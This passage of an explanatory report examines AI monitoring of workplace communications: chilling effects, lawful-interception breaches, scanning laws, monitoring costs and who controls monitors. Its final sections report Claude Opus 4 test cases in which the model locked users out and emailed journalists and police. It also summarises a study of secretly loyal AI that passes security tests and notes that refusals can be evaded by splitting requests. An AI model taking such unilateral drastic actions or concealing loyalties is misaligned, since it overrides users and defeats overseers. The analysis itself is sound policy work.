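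Other events could explain part of the fall. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, for example, may have increased interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later decline look steeper. The data count page views rather than people, so they can't distinguish a few heavy readers stopping from many occasional readers stopping. Penney also chose the articles by subject rather than at random.

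Elizabeth Stoycheff's experiment avoids confusing the effect of surveillance with the effects of other events. Participants read an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes on the Islamic State group in Iraq and said how willing they would be to express an opinion on it. Stoycheff reminded about half of them of the National Security Agency's monitoring, according to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*. According to Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, the experiment builds on the "spiral of silence", the theory that people who think they are in a minority keep their views to themselves. The reminder strengthened this tendency mainly among people who considered the surveillance justified.

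That finding suggests that employers may not prevent a chilling effect by persuading staff of a monitor's value, because the people who accept the monitor may change their behavior most. But the experiment was small (255 participants according to Elektor, 224 according to Social Science Space (2016)), and it measured what people said they would do about a made-up post.

It is hard to know whether the effect would be larger or smaller in an office. An employer can dismiss someone over a message, which makes it a more immediate threat than an intelligence agency. But many employees already assume that the company can read their work email, so an AI monitor may not change much for them. The spiral of silence is probably the most relevant part, because a person who suspects fraud when everyone else on the call seems content is alone in that view, like the Arup employee who put aside his doubts.

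### Bankers' unrecorded messages

The largest known case of staff discussing work out of their employers' sight occurred on Wall Street. In December 2021, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the record-keeping rules for US securities firms, fined JPMorgan's securities arm $125 million for failing to keep business messages that staff had sent on personal devices. In September 2022, it announced penalties of more than $1.1 billion against 16 firms for similar failures between January 2018 and September 2021. The employees involved included supervisors and senior executives, some of whom were responsible for enforcing the rules.

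These cases show that recording official channels doesn't keep conversations on them, even where the law requires it and the penalties are large. They are weaker evidence that recording drove people to other channels. Clients may prefer WhatsApp, and a banker who has a client's mobile number will find it quicker to reply by text. The pandemic sent many people home partway through the period, although the violations began two years before the pandemic did. Supervisors who broke the rules themselves also had little reason to stop others.

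The SEC's cases against firms that failed to keep records of staff messages have no comparison group. Staff in industries without record-keeping rules also text each other about work, but no regulator counts their messages or fines their employers. To tell whether employees used private messaging to avoid monitoring or because it was convenient, one would need to know whether its use increased after a firm introduced recording, or whether staff moved sensitive topics to private channels and kept routine ones on recorded channels. The SEC had to establish only that the firms had failed to keep the records, not why employees had used private messaging.

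A monitor on the bank's own systems would have missed these conversations, whatever the motive for them. A bank could extend its recording to private apps, as TeleMessage's customers did, but that would create another store of readable messages and give staff a reason to find another app.

### Whistleblowing and AI recorders

Research on AI recorders in meetings and on whistleblowing under AI monitoring has lagged well behind the products. Scientific American's 2026 overview, which draws on interviews with both König and Ravid, cites no study of either topic. The closest thing to direct evidence is that some corporate lawyers remove AI notetakers, but they do so to guard against lawsuits, and a junior employee in front of a manager may behave quite differently.

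Monitoring probably affects whistleblowers. A monitor that looks for leaks may flag an engineer who sends documents to a safety regulator as readily as one who sends them to a competitor, because the two actions look much the same. Reporting inside the company carries a different risk. If an employee complains in chat about a department head, the monitor may alert an administrator who reports to that department head. Metadata alone could identify someone who contacted the compliance office ten minutes after a tense meeting.

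Wolff and colleagues' finding about managers' access suggests that employees who want to report wrongdoing would be anxious, though it doesn't establish how many would stay silent. Some would probably contact a regulator or a journalist from a personal phone instead. The wrongdoing would still come out, but the employer would lose the chance to fix it early. An employer could reduce this risk by excluding its reporting line from the monitor, as long as staff could confirm this.

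A fall in reports of misconduct could mean that the monitor had prevented misconduct or that people had stopped speaking up. An anonymous survey that asked staff what misconduct they had witnessed, and whether they had reported it, would help a firm tell the two apart.

### Deterring harassment

Defenders of monitoring reply that some speech should be deterred. On an unmonitored channel, a manager can send sexual comments to a trainee without witnesses. If software is likely to flag the comments, the manager may stop, and the trainee may be safer without having to complain.

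Monitoring can deter specific violations that it records. In a 2020 study cited by Scientific American, electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours, but more likely to crash. Police body cameras are perhaps a closer parallel to workplace communication monitors, because they record how people treat each other. König points to growing evidence that they don't significantly change the behaviour of police or the public over the long term, and argues that people get used to being recorded.

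Workers may nevertheless want a record for their own protection. *Working in the Age of Ubiquitous Scrutiny* studies a US police department whose officers were recorded by both their employer's body cameras and citizens' phones. It argues that the citizens' filming made the employer's monitoring seem more legitimate. Call-centre staff who deal with abusive customers might feel the same way about recorded calls. This supports keeping evidence that workers can use more strongly than it supports scanning what they say to each other.

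There is little evidence that message monitoring reduces harassment between colleagues. The 2022 meta-analysis found slightly more counterproductive behaviour under monitoring, but that category includes loafing and wasting supplies as well as humiliating a colleague. Harassment could therefore have fallen while the other behaviours increased.

A content monitor would probably deter people who write carelessly or in anger. A deliberate harasser can use a private phone or wait until the office is empty, which leaves the victim with no record. The monitor could also expose a victim before she is ready. If she quotes the abuse in a message to a friend at work, the software may flag her words and send her name to human resources. A button for reporting messages would let her decide when to come forward, although it would not help someone too frightened to press it.

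## What wiretap-access systems show about built-in listening

For decades, telephone companies have had equipment built into their networks that lets authorities access communications with legal permission. This is called lawful interception. AI monitors in offices are too new to have much of a security record, but wiretap systems have a long one that includes two serious failures.

### How an order becomes a wiretap

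The main US law on this equipment is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA). Police used to tap a phone by attaching wires to its line, and Congress worried that digital switches and mobile phones would make that impossible. CALEA requires carriers to design their equipment so that a tap will work once a court has approved it, but the law does not itself give anyone permission to listen.

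Under CALEA, a carrier must be able to pick out one subscriber's communications without collecting anyone else's. It must also supply metadata, such as the numbers dialled, and deliver both to a government office away from its own premises. The subscriber should not notice the interception. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates carriers, extended these duties to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect to ordinary numbers. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key, so the police can't use CALEA to read most end-to-end encrypted chat.

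In a criminal case, investigators first apply to a judge. They must show probable cause to believe that someone is committing one of a list of serious crimes and that the tap will capture conversations about it. They must also explain why ordinary methods have failed or would probably fail. The order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can renew it. (Intelligence agencies apply to a separate court, and metadata alone requires much less evidence.)

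The agency then sends the order to the carrier's security office. An employee there checks it and enters the target's number into a management program, which sets the switch to copy that person's calls to the agency. CALEA requires a carrier's employee to take part in activating any tap on the carrier's premises, so the police can't start one there alone.

Each agency knows its own targets. The carrier's security staff can see the targets of every agency that uses the carrier's network, and an outside firm hired to process orders may see them too. Other engineers shouldn't be able to see the list. This secrecy protects investigations, but it also leaves very few people who could notice an unauthorized tap.

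### The tapping of Greek officials

Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile operator, ran its network on Ericsson switches that came with basic elements of an interception feature preinstalled, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006). To use the feature, an operator had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars for more hardware, software and passwords, and both companies said Vodafone had not done so. In 2004 somebody planted software in the network that switched the feature on anyway.

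The planted software was 6,500 lines of code in a specialist language called PLEX, according to The Register (2007). It made the switches send a second copy of each target's calls to "shadow" phones, where the eavesdroppers could listen or record. The intruders returned periodically to update the lists of monitored numbers and shadow phones. According to a passage quoted by 404TechSupport, they kept these visits out of all the logs and hid the software from administrators doing routine maintenance. Vodafone had not bought the system for managing taps, so it had no official list of taps to check against its switches' activity.

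Vodafone found the software by accident after asking Ericsson to investigate why some text messages were not arriving. On 9 March 2005, Costas Tsalikidis, the engineer in charge of Vodafone's network planning, died in an apparent suicide. The next day, the Greek prime minister learned that someone was bugging his phone. *How the Greek cell phone network was compromised* (Granneman, 2008) quotes an account that lists the mayor of Athens and at least 100 dignitaries among the other targets, including an employee of the US embassy.

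Vodafone hampered the investigation by erasing the rogue software instead of watching what it did, which probably warned whoever was running it. It also erased important log data and, in July 2005, destroyed the visitor books at one exchange. Greek regulators fined the company €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis, who reconstructed the case in *The Athens Affair* (2007), could not tell whether outsiders had broken in on their own or with help from someone inside.

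The switches already contained code for copying a call without the caller noticing. Without it, the intruders would have had to write and hide that code too, though people this skilled might have found another way to listen. The case also shows that leaving a listening feature switched off gives little protection. An employer whose office software includes a monitor it has never activated could be similarly exposed, depending on what an intruder would need to turn it on.

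### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is a hacking group that Orion Policy Institute's *APT Profile* (2026) links to China's Ministry of State Security. It breached at least nine US telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. It also targeted the phones of leading politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. US officials consider the hack one of the worst cyber-espionage cases in recent history, according to Gallagher's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026).

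In November 2024 the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed in a joint statement that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied certain information that US law enforcement had requested under court orders, the agencies confirmed. They did not specify in the statement which systems that information came from or whether it included lists of targets. The common claim that the case proves hackers used CALEA's back door therefore goes further than the official account.

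The more alarming details come from newspaper reports based on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that the hackers had access, possibly for months, to systems that carriers use for court-authorised wiretaps. The New York Times reported the following month that the hackers had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers the Justice Department was monitoring. If so, China could have worked out which of its agents the United States had discovered and which it had missed. The joint statement is consistent with both reports but does not confirm them.

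It is also unclear how much of the damage depended on built-in interception. Carriers keep call records for billing and carry unencrypted calls whether or not they can tap them, so the hackers could have stolen much of the same data without CALEA. The networks had other weaknesses, and a report that CISA commissioned in 2022 had already warned of "major structural vulnerabilities", including SS7, an old protocol that telephone networks use to exchange signals. A former official told Gallagher that Salt Typhoon used SS7 for some early reconnaissance, though not to break in. Salt Typhoon is therefore weaker evidence than the Greek case that interception features help intruders listen, though it better supports the claim that a surveillance system's records are worth stealing.

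By late 2026, the US debate was mostly about who should have prevented the breaches. CISA had withheld the 2022 report for four years. Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards on phone companies before the hacks, although Congress might not have acted. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that CALEA itself required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access, but withdrew the ruling that November.

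A House investigation found in August 2026 that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite earlier crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This doesn't prove that the carrier took part, because internet traffic routinely crosses networks whose owners have nothing to do with it. Chinese experts quoted in *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026) said the investigation's claims lacked a factual basis.

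### The argument of *Keys Under Doormats*

Many well-known computer security specialists opposed building more access of this kind well before Salt Typhoon. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest and a dozen colleagues responded to American and British officials who wanted a guaranteed way to read encrypted messages.

Their argument starts from how good encryption works. Many messaging apps use a new key for each conversation or message and then delete it, so a thief who steals today's key can't read last month's chats. If the police must be able to read those chats later, somebody has to keep the keys or some other means of recovering the text. The access requirement therefore removes a protection that engineers deliberately added.

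An access system also adds complexity, because it has to work with many apps, devices and police forces, and each new part can interact with the others in ways nobody planned. Testing it is harder than usual because agencies want to use it secretly, which limits who may examine it. Susan Landau, one of the paper's co-authors, has written elsewhere that when the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches built to comply with CALEA, it found security problems in every one.

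The access system also concentrates risk. Attackers can focus on whichever company, agency or third party holds the keys, and a single theft could expose everyone. Misuse is hard to discover because the system hides improper wiretaps from their targets just as it hides proper ones. In Greece, more than 100 prominent people, including the head of government, were wiretapped without noticing.

*Keys Under Doormats* also raises the question of which governments would get access. A company that builds access for the United States will find it hard to refuse China, and a court in one country can't supervise the police in another.

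### Who changes the list?

Client-side scanning seems to avoid some of these problems because it runs on the user's own device, leaves the encryption intact and reports only the content it is designed to detect. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, many of whom had worked on the earlier paper, examined this idea in *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021) after Apple proposed to scan users' iCloud uploads for images of child sexual abuse.

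Scanning software works in two main ways. One is perceptual hashing, which turns each picture into a short fingerprint that barely changes if someone resizes or re-encodes the picture. The software compares these fingerprints with a list of fingerprints of known abuse images, supplied by a child-protection organisation. The other is machine learning, in which developers train a model on examples to recognise new material of the same type. Both methods produce some false positives, and people who understand them can evade them.

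Abelson and colleagues concentrate on the list of image fingerprints that the phone checks for. A fingerprint doesn't show what the original picture was, so users can't tell whether the list contains only abuse images or also includes, say, a banned political cartoon. The organisation that supplies the list updates it regularly, and the phone checks for whatever is on it. Only policy limits the scan to illegal images, and a software update could extend it to text or voice. They expect governments to press for both changes, because "once capabilities are built, reasons will be found to make use of them".

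They therefore describe client-side scanning as bulk interception spread across millions of separate devices, and argue that the law should treat it like wiretapping. They note that antivirus software also scans a device, but to protect its user rather than to work against them. The 2024 version of the paper reports that Apple appeared to have withdrawn the most ambitious parts of its design, which they considered a serious attempt by talented people.

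The prediction about expansion is a political judgement, and a country with strong courts might resist the pressure. The technical point is harder to rebut, and it applies more strongly to an office monitor that uses a language model. Somebody has to collect examples and distribute their fingerprints before a fingerprint scanner can find a new kind of material, whereas Gosmar and Dahl's monitor can be redirected by adding a sentence to its prompt.

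### The case for access under warrant

Officials who support access believe that no private space should be completely beyond the reach of a court. With a warrant, the police can search a house, a safe or a bank account. These officials see no reason why a messaging company's choice of encryption should put conversations off limits, particularly in cases of child abuse or terrorism. US judges approve a few thousand criminal wiretaps in a typical year. Most attract no attention, so a list of famous failures leaves out the cases they helped to solve.

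They also argue that security doesn't have to be perfect. In a 2019 speech William Barr, then US attorney general, compared two hypothetical systems. One gave users 99% security and the police 80% of the access they might want, while the other gave users 99.5% security and the police no access. Barr thought society should clearly choose the first. The comparison is partly fair, since every useful system carries some risk. But Barr treated the lost half a percentage point as a small, scattered loss, and a break-in at a central access point could expose everybody at once.

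The most detailed proposals came from Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior technical staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate* (2018), they accepted that governments should not have unrestricted access and could not expect to succeed every time. They suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a group chat or call. The encryption would still work, but the investigator would have a key. An AI notetaker joins an encrypted meeting in much the same way, but it usually appears in the participant list.

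This "ghost" proposal needs no master key, and the company would use it against one suspect at a time. In 2019 Apple, Google, WhatsApp and dozens of other signatories objected that apps would have to mislead users about who was in a conversation. Anyone who gained control of the function could also add themselves to conversations. In a 2022 paper on child safety, Levy and Robinson argued that client-side scanning could be safe in many situations with suitable safeguards. Apple's design had already included one such safeguard by using only fingerprints that child-safety organisations in at least two countries had supplied. That makes it harder for a single government to slip something onto the list, though it wouldn't stop governments that cooperate.

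The two sides are partly answering different questions. Warrants restrain honest agencies and leave evidence against dishonest ones, but they don't stop intruders who use the system without one. Neither the Greek case nor Salt Typhoon shows that judges approve bad wiretaps. After Salt Typhoon, CISA and FBI officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging. The FBI preferred "responsibly managed" encryption, meaning encryption that lets the provider produce readable messages for a court.

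### The EU's rules on scanning private messages

The European Union has been arguing over the same choice since May 2022, when the European Commission proposed a regulation against child sexual abuse that opponents call "Chat Control". The original draft included client-side scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. According to *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament rejected the scanning, and the member states also rejected it after years of negotiation.

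An interim regulation lets messaging companies scan for abuse material if they choose to. An earlier version expired in April 2026. On 9 July, 314 members of Parliament voted to reject its replacement and 276 to keep it, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The text was not rejected, because rejection at that stage requires a majority of all members, including those who don't vote. Parliament added an exemption for end-to-end encrypted messages, which the member states accepted later that month. The rules now run until 3 April 2028.

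The conditions are stricter than those on a typical office monitor. The text that Parliament adopted, printed in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), excludes audio. Companies must delete data at once if they find nothing suspicious, and within 12 months if they do. A person must confirm any newly discovered material before the company reports it. Companies also have to publish their false positive rates every year. Software that scans text may detect patterns that suggest abuse but must not be able to work out the substance of a message. A monitor built on a language model could hardly meet that last condition, because it works by interpreting what people write. (The regulation covers messaging companies that scan for child abuse, so it doesn't bind an employer that checks its own systems for fraud.)

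The permanent law is still unsettled. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a diplomatic cable from November cited in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament's negotiators want to limit searches to specific users and known material, with a judge's approval. The negotiators had provisionally agreed to exclude encrypted messages.

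That agreement now looks less secure. In a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, which is chairing the member states' side of the talks, proposed dropping the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the German bar association warned this could permit client-side scanning after all. The next round of talks is due on 8 December 2026. If it fails, the interim rules and their exemption for encryption continue.

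Campaigners on both sides have increased the pressure. The Internet Watch Foundation, which collects and verifies reports of abuse images, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the parties agreed without delay, according to O’Keeffe (2026) in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, which Breyer (2026) publicised in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*.

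### How well the comparison fits an office

An AI monitor resembles a wiretap system in some ways and message scanning in others.

| | Court-ordered wiretap | Voluntary scanning under the EU's interim rules | AI monitor at the example firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose messages it covers | Those of the target and the people they talk to | Those of all users, except encrypted ones | Those of all 10,000 staff and their outside contacts |
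| Who approves a search | A judge, for each target | The messaging company, for everyone at once | The employer, for everyone at once |
| What it looks for | Evidence of the crimes in the order | Child sexual abuse | Whatever the administrator has set |
| Whether people know | Not while it is running | The company must tell users that it scans | Depends on the employer and local law |

The comparison holds best for central access, since one break-in can expose many people's messages, as it did at TeleMessage. The monitor's prompt and flags are also its equivalent of the wiretap target list. An impostor who read the prompt could learn which phrases and requests to avoid. A spy on the staff who read the flags could find out whether the security team suspected anything, much as China may have done with the Justice Department's list.

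Hidden use may be even harder to discover in an office than it was in Greece, where the eavesdroppers' software exposed them by interfering with text messages. An office monitor that only listens causes no such faults, so staff would see no difference if someone secretly set it to search for an additional topic or ignore a particular account.

The comparison with wiretap access is weaker in other respects. The employer owns the system and can usually read ordinary office chat already, so the objection that access breaks good encryption mostly doesn't apply unless the firm uses end-to-end encryption. A monitor that runs inside the chat service that already stores the messages adds flags and new ways to search. One that sends every message to a vendor and then to a model provider adds two more companies for an intruder to attack.

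Disclosure also matters, because employees who know about a monitor can complain, ask what it does, or keep personal matters off it, whereas the target of a secret wiretap has no chance to object. But employees can know that a monitor exists without knowing what it is currently searching for. A firm can reasonably argue that its staff's business messages were never private from it, but that argument doesn't cover outsiders, such as a supplier or an employee's spouse who rings during a recorded call.

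An ordinary retailer is also a much less tempting target than a national phone network. Few intelligence services would write 6,500 lines of specialist code to read a retailer's staff rota. Some might well do so to spy on a defence contractor or an AI developer, and those employers also have the best reasons to want a monitor.

An office monitor is more intrusive than a wiretap in one respect, because it normally covers everyone from the start. Even the system CALEA's critics describe has to ignore anyone without an order against them. Suppose the example firm needed separate approval for each person whose messages it read, and had ten people under investigation. At 40 messages each, the monitor would copy 400 messages a day instead of all 400,000, and a thief would find correspondingly little.

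The firm could not run its whole defence by deciding separately whether to monitor each person. Investigators can get a wiretap order because they have a suspect, but nobody can name the person who will impersonate the finance director next week, so a fraud check has to examine messages from people who have done nothing suspicious. A search for the source of a leak, however, often starts from a particular document and a short list of people who had access to it. In that case, the firm could require a separate decision for each person before anyone, or any software, reads their messages.

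## Who controls the monitor, and what AI changes about that power

A firm that requires separate approval before anyone reads an employee's messages still has to choose who gives it. If an executive embarrassed by a leak also approves the search for the leaker, the requirement protects nobody. Most employees have little say in how their employer sets up a monitor, so they depend heavily on the few people who do.

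### Six decisions

Control over a monitor consists mostly of six decisions. The table shows a typical arrangement in a large firm, though practice varies, and in a small firm one person may make all six.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | How that person could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Whose messages the monitor covers | Senior management, with legal and security advice | Cover only the team that is trying to form a union |
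| What counts as a violation | Compliance or personnel staff, often starting from the vendor's templates | Add criticism of management to the list |
| Who sees the flags | The head of compliance or security | Send complaints about a manager to that manager |
| Who may search stored messages | Whoever assigns roles in the software, usually in IT | Give a friend access to a rival's messages |
| Who is exempt | Senior management | Exempt themselves |
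| Who can switch it off | IT administrators, on management's orders | Pause it while a fraud is under way |

In Communication Compliance, the part of Purview that checks staff messages, most of these decisions are settings. According to Microsoft's *Introduction to communication compliance policies*, a policy determines which people and messages are reviewed, what conditions a message must meet and who reviews it. An administrator with the right role can create or delete a policy. The firm can also use an ordinary distribution list to specify "excluded users", so it could easily exempt its executive committee.

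The product has some safeguards against abuse. Microsoft lets employers divide the work so that IT staff set up the roles and policies while separate investigators and reviewers handle the messages. This helps less if both groups report to the same executive. Microsoft also requires the employer to turn on an audit log, which records what reviewers do and any change to a policy. The log could reveal that somebody excluded the finance director from monitoring, but only if someone independent of the director reads it.

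Default settings matter too, because busy firms often leave them unchanged. Microsoft's *Create and manage communication compliance policies* describes one policy, apparently for messages that employees report. By default, its reviewers are all the compliance administrators or, if there are none, everyone with the organisation's highest administrative role. Microsoft advises firms to replace them immediately with suitable people, such as a compliance officer or personnel staff. A firm that ignored this advice might let its IT administrators read a trainee's report of harassment.

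### What it costs to read everything

Employers had most of these powers before AI, but could rarely afford the labour to use them fully (about 1,100 hours to read one day's messages at the example firm). The cost of having a language model read them instead is:

daily cost = messages × [(input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)]

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, each about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose the model receives 1,000 tokens for each message: 500 of instructions, 400 of earlier conversation and 100 for the message. It returns 50 tokens, enough for a score and a short reason. At 400,000 messages a day, that makes 400 million input tokens and 20 million output tokens.

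GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's low-cost model, costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). At those prices, 400 million input tokens would cost $40 and 20 million output tokens would cost $10.

| Reader | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per day | Cost per year of 250 working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $50 | $12,500 |
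| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $170 | $42,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5 | $2 / $10 | $1,000 | $250,000 |
| People paid $30 an hour | None | About $33,000 | About $8.3 million |

Using Luna to read everything an employee writes would cost the firm $1.25 a year. The discount in OpenAI's *Flagship models* would cut the daily bill to $30 if the firm could wait up to eight hours for results, but a warning that late wouldn't stop a fraudulent payment. Sending 5,000 tokens per message instead of 1,000, to include much more of the conversation, would raise the daily bill to $210.

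These figures cover only the model, and a finished product costs more. Luna is meant for simple, well-defined jobs such as summarising, so it may miss a patient manipulator whom a stronger model would catch. But even the most expensive model in the table costs about a thirtieth as much as human readers.

Phone and video calls are more expensive to monitor, but not by enough to deter a large employer. Google sells transcription for about half a cent a minute. If each of the firm's staff spent an hour a day in calls with an average of four participants, transcribing the 2,500 hours of calls would cost $750 a day.

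AI also makes old messages cheap to search. The seven-year store described earlier holds 700 million messages, which would take people about 1.9 million hours to read. Luna could process them for roughly $7,000 if the firm sent them in large batches, so that the instructions added little to the total cost. At that price, an executive could search the whole archive to answer a new question, such as who had ever doubted a particular merger.

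Human review is now the expensive part of monitoring. At $30 an hour, checking the example firm's 2,000 daily false flags for five minutes each would cost about $5,000 a day, a hundred times as much as using Luna to read all the messages. Employers have to pay for that review if they want to treat flagged staff fairly, but they can get a list of suspects without it.

### OpenAI's search for leakers

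OpenAI has reportedly used a search of this kind on its own staff. Palazzolo's *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, published in February 2026 by the technology news site The Information, reported that the custom ChatGPT had access to employees' Slack messages, email and documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives its text to the system. The system then looks for files or channels that contained the same information, identifies who had access to them, and suggests possible sources.

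The story comes from one unnamed person familiar with the matter. It is unclear whether the search has ever caught anyone, who must approve a search, or whether it covers senior executives. It is also unclear what makes this version of ChatGPT special, though The Decoder guesses that it could be an internal data-analysis agent that OpenAI's engineers had recently described. The search probably covers most written conversation, since former employees told The Information that everyone at the company, which had about 3,000 staff at the time, constantly used Slack to discuss work.

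In the method Palazzolo reported, the system searches everyone's messages and files before it produces a list of suspects, so nobody can approve the search person by person.

If each confidential document at the example firm is open to 200 of its 10,000 staff, one leak produces a list of 200 possible sources, nearly all of them innocent. If a second leak came from an unrelated document, about 4 innocent people would be on both lists by chance, and after a third leak probably none would remain. Repeated leaks could therefore expose a source quickly. In practice, people on the same project have access to the same files, so a leaker's closest colleagues might stay on the list after every leak. A leaker who heard the information in conversation, without having access to the document, wouldn't be on the list at all.

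None of these steps depends on why the information got out, so the search can point to a whistleblower as easily as to a thief. A search that starts from news articles is more likely to find a whistleblower, because a competitor that buys secrets has no reason to publish them. Security staff could use the same tool to look for thieves by starting from a rival's product or a stolen file offered for sale.

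OpenAI has good reasons to look for leaks, since an article about an unreleased product can help its rivals as much as a theft would. But once it identifies a source, the company itself decides whether a disclosure that embarrassed it was theft, gossip or a legitimate warning. In 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo reported that one belonged to a team working on AI safety and the other had also spent time on it, and that it was not clear what they had leaked. Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the dismissals protected the company's security or punished a disclosure in the public interest, and a faster search for the source of the leak would not have changed that.

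### Fewer people who can refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about a far greater danger, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state. Its central argument is that anyone seeking to take power has so far needed many other people to cooperate. A coup could fail if enough soldiers and officials refused to carry out orders.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. The head of an AI project could build systems that pass security tests but are secretly loyal to that person. A few insiders might also keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them for planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

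An AI monitor removes a similar check on a much smaller scale. To find out which staff were criticising the company, the example firm's chief executive would once have needed about 140 people to read the messages. Several might have refused, and any of them could have told a colleague or a journalist. With a language model, the chief executive needs only one administrator willing to add a sentence to the prompt.

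The argument applies much less well to acting on what the monitor finds. A monitor replaces the people who watch, but the firm still needs its engineers and clerks, who can resign, organise or sue. The chief executive would generally need managers, personnel staff and lawyers to help dismiss the critics, and any of them could object. Courts and regulators also remain outside the firm's control, whereas the leaders of a successful coup could take them over. AI therefore gives an employer much more knowledge of its staff but only somewhat more power to act on that knowledge.

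AI developers are a special case because their own leaders could be building secretly loyal systems. Engineers would be best placed to notice, and outsiders might find out only if one of them gave a warning. A tool that quickly identifies people who talk to outsiders would weaken that protection, even if the company had installed it to stop theft. This concern is precautionary, since there is no public evidence that any developer has used a leak search to conceal such a plan.

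### The companies behind the monitor

A developer could also train its language model to refuse requests such as one for a list of union supporters, which would restore a little of the resistance that human readers used to provide. An employer could get around the refusal by choosing another model or by breaking the request into innocent-looking steps. The developer would also set rules for offices it knows nothing about. If thousands of employers used the same model, one update could change what counts as a threat or a joke in all of their offices.

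Competition limits this power, because models are fairly easy to replace. Franzen's price comparison includes models from more than ten companies, several of them about as cheap as Luna. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027, which would raise the example firm's daily bill from $375 to $750, but the firm could simply switch. It could also run a model on its own computers, as Gosmar and Dahl did, and send no messages to a model provider. (Google uses content from its free service to improve its products but doesn't do so with paid customers' content, so even a firm trying out a monitor would have a reason to pay.)

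Chat platforms are harder to leave because they hold years of messages and everyone in the firm has to move together. The platform's owner can also profit from monitoring, as Microsoft does by selling Purview. UC Today points out that Salesforce, which owns Slack, has an obvious interest in getting employers to make more conversation readable by AI. A Salesforce executive called accessible information "the fuel that powers the innovation".

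An agreement between suppliers can determine which AI tools an employer gets. The Information reported that OpenAI had built a feature for searching Slack from ChatGPT and that some customers had tested it. Weeks before the planned launch, managers told the engineers that the integration was no longer possible. The engineers didn't learn why, so the episode doesn't prove that Slack blocked a competitor. The customers waiting for the feature evidently had no part in the decision.

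Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. An employer could similarly have a second company's model recheck a sample of messages. That might reveal that the first model wasn't flagging a certain kind of misconduct, perhaps including misconduct by its own supplier. However, another company would then receive some of the messages.

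### Monitors that report on their own initiative

Most monitors send a flag to a person inside the firm, who decides what to do. An AI agent that can send email could instead contact the police, a regulator or a newspaper. Anthropic reported behaviour of this kind in its May 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4. The model frequently took drastic steps in tests where its users were doing something seriously wrong and it had access to the command line and an instruction like "take initiative". These steps included locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. The situations were artificial and the model was working as an assistant, not a monitor, but the tests showed that this possibility is more than hypothetical.

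An AI monitor is appealing because nobody could bury its reports of wrongdoing. A guilty executive can fire a compliance officer or frighten a junior accountant into silence, but an AI monitor has no salary or career to lose. People who noticed the same wrongdoing also wouldn't have to risk their own jobs by reporting it.

Current error rates make this very hard to justify. Even if the example firm's monitor wrongly reported only one harmless message in a million, a false positive rate 5,000 times lower than the one assumed earlier, it would send the authorities about 100 false accusations every year. If many large employers had such monitors, regulators would probably start to ignore the reports.

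The monitor could also lack information that would explain a suspicious message, such as an in-person conversation or advice from a lawyer. An employee could plant forged messages to make it report a rival. A human whistleblower can also make mistakes or lie, but an investigator can question that person about what they saw and hold them responsible for a malicious report.

A less risky arrangement is for the firm to decide in advance where serious flags go. For example, the monitor could send a flag about the head of compliance to the board's audit committee. That would make the flag harder for the head of compliance to suppress, and a person would still check it before an accusation left the firm.

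### Monitoring executives

Someone who worries about abuse of power might want more monitoring of executives. They can approve large payments, override ordinary controls and end the careers of people who complain. A monitor that covered executives on the same terms as everyone else could expose a fraud that subordinates were afraid to mention.

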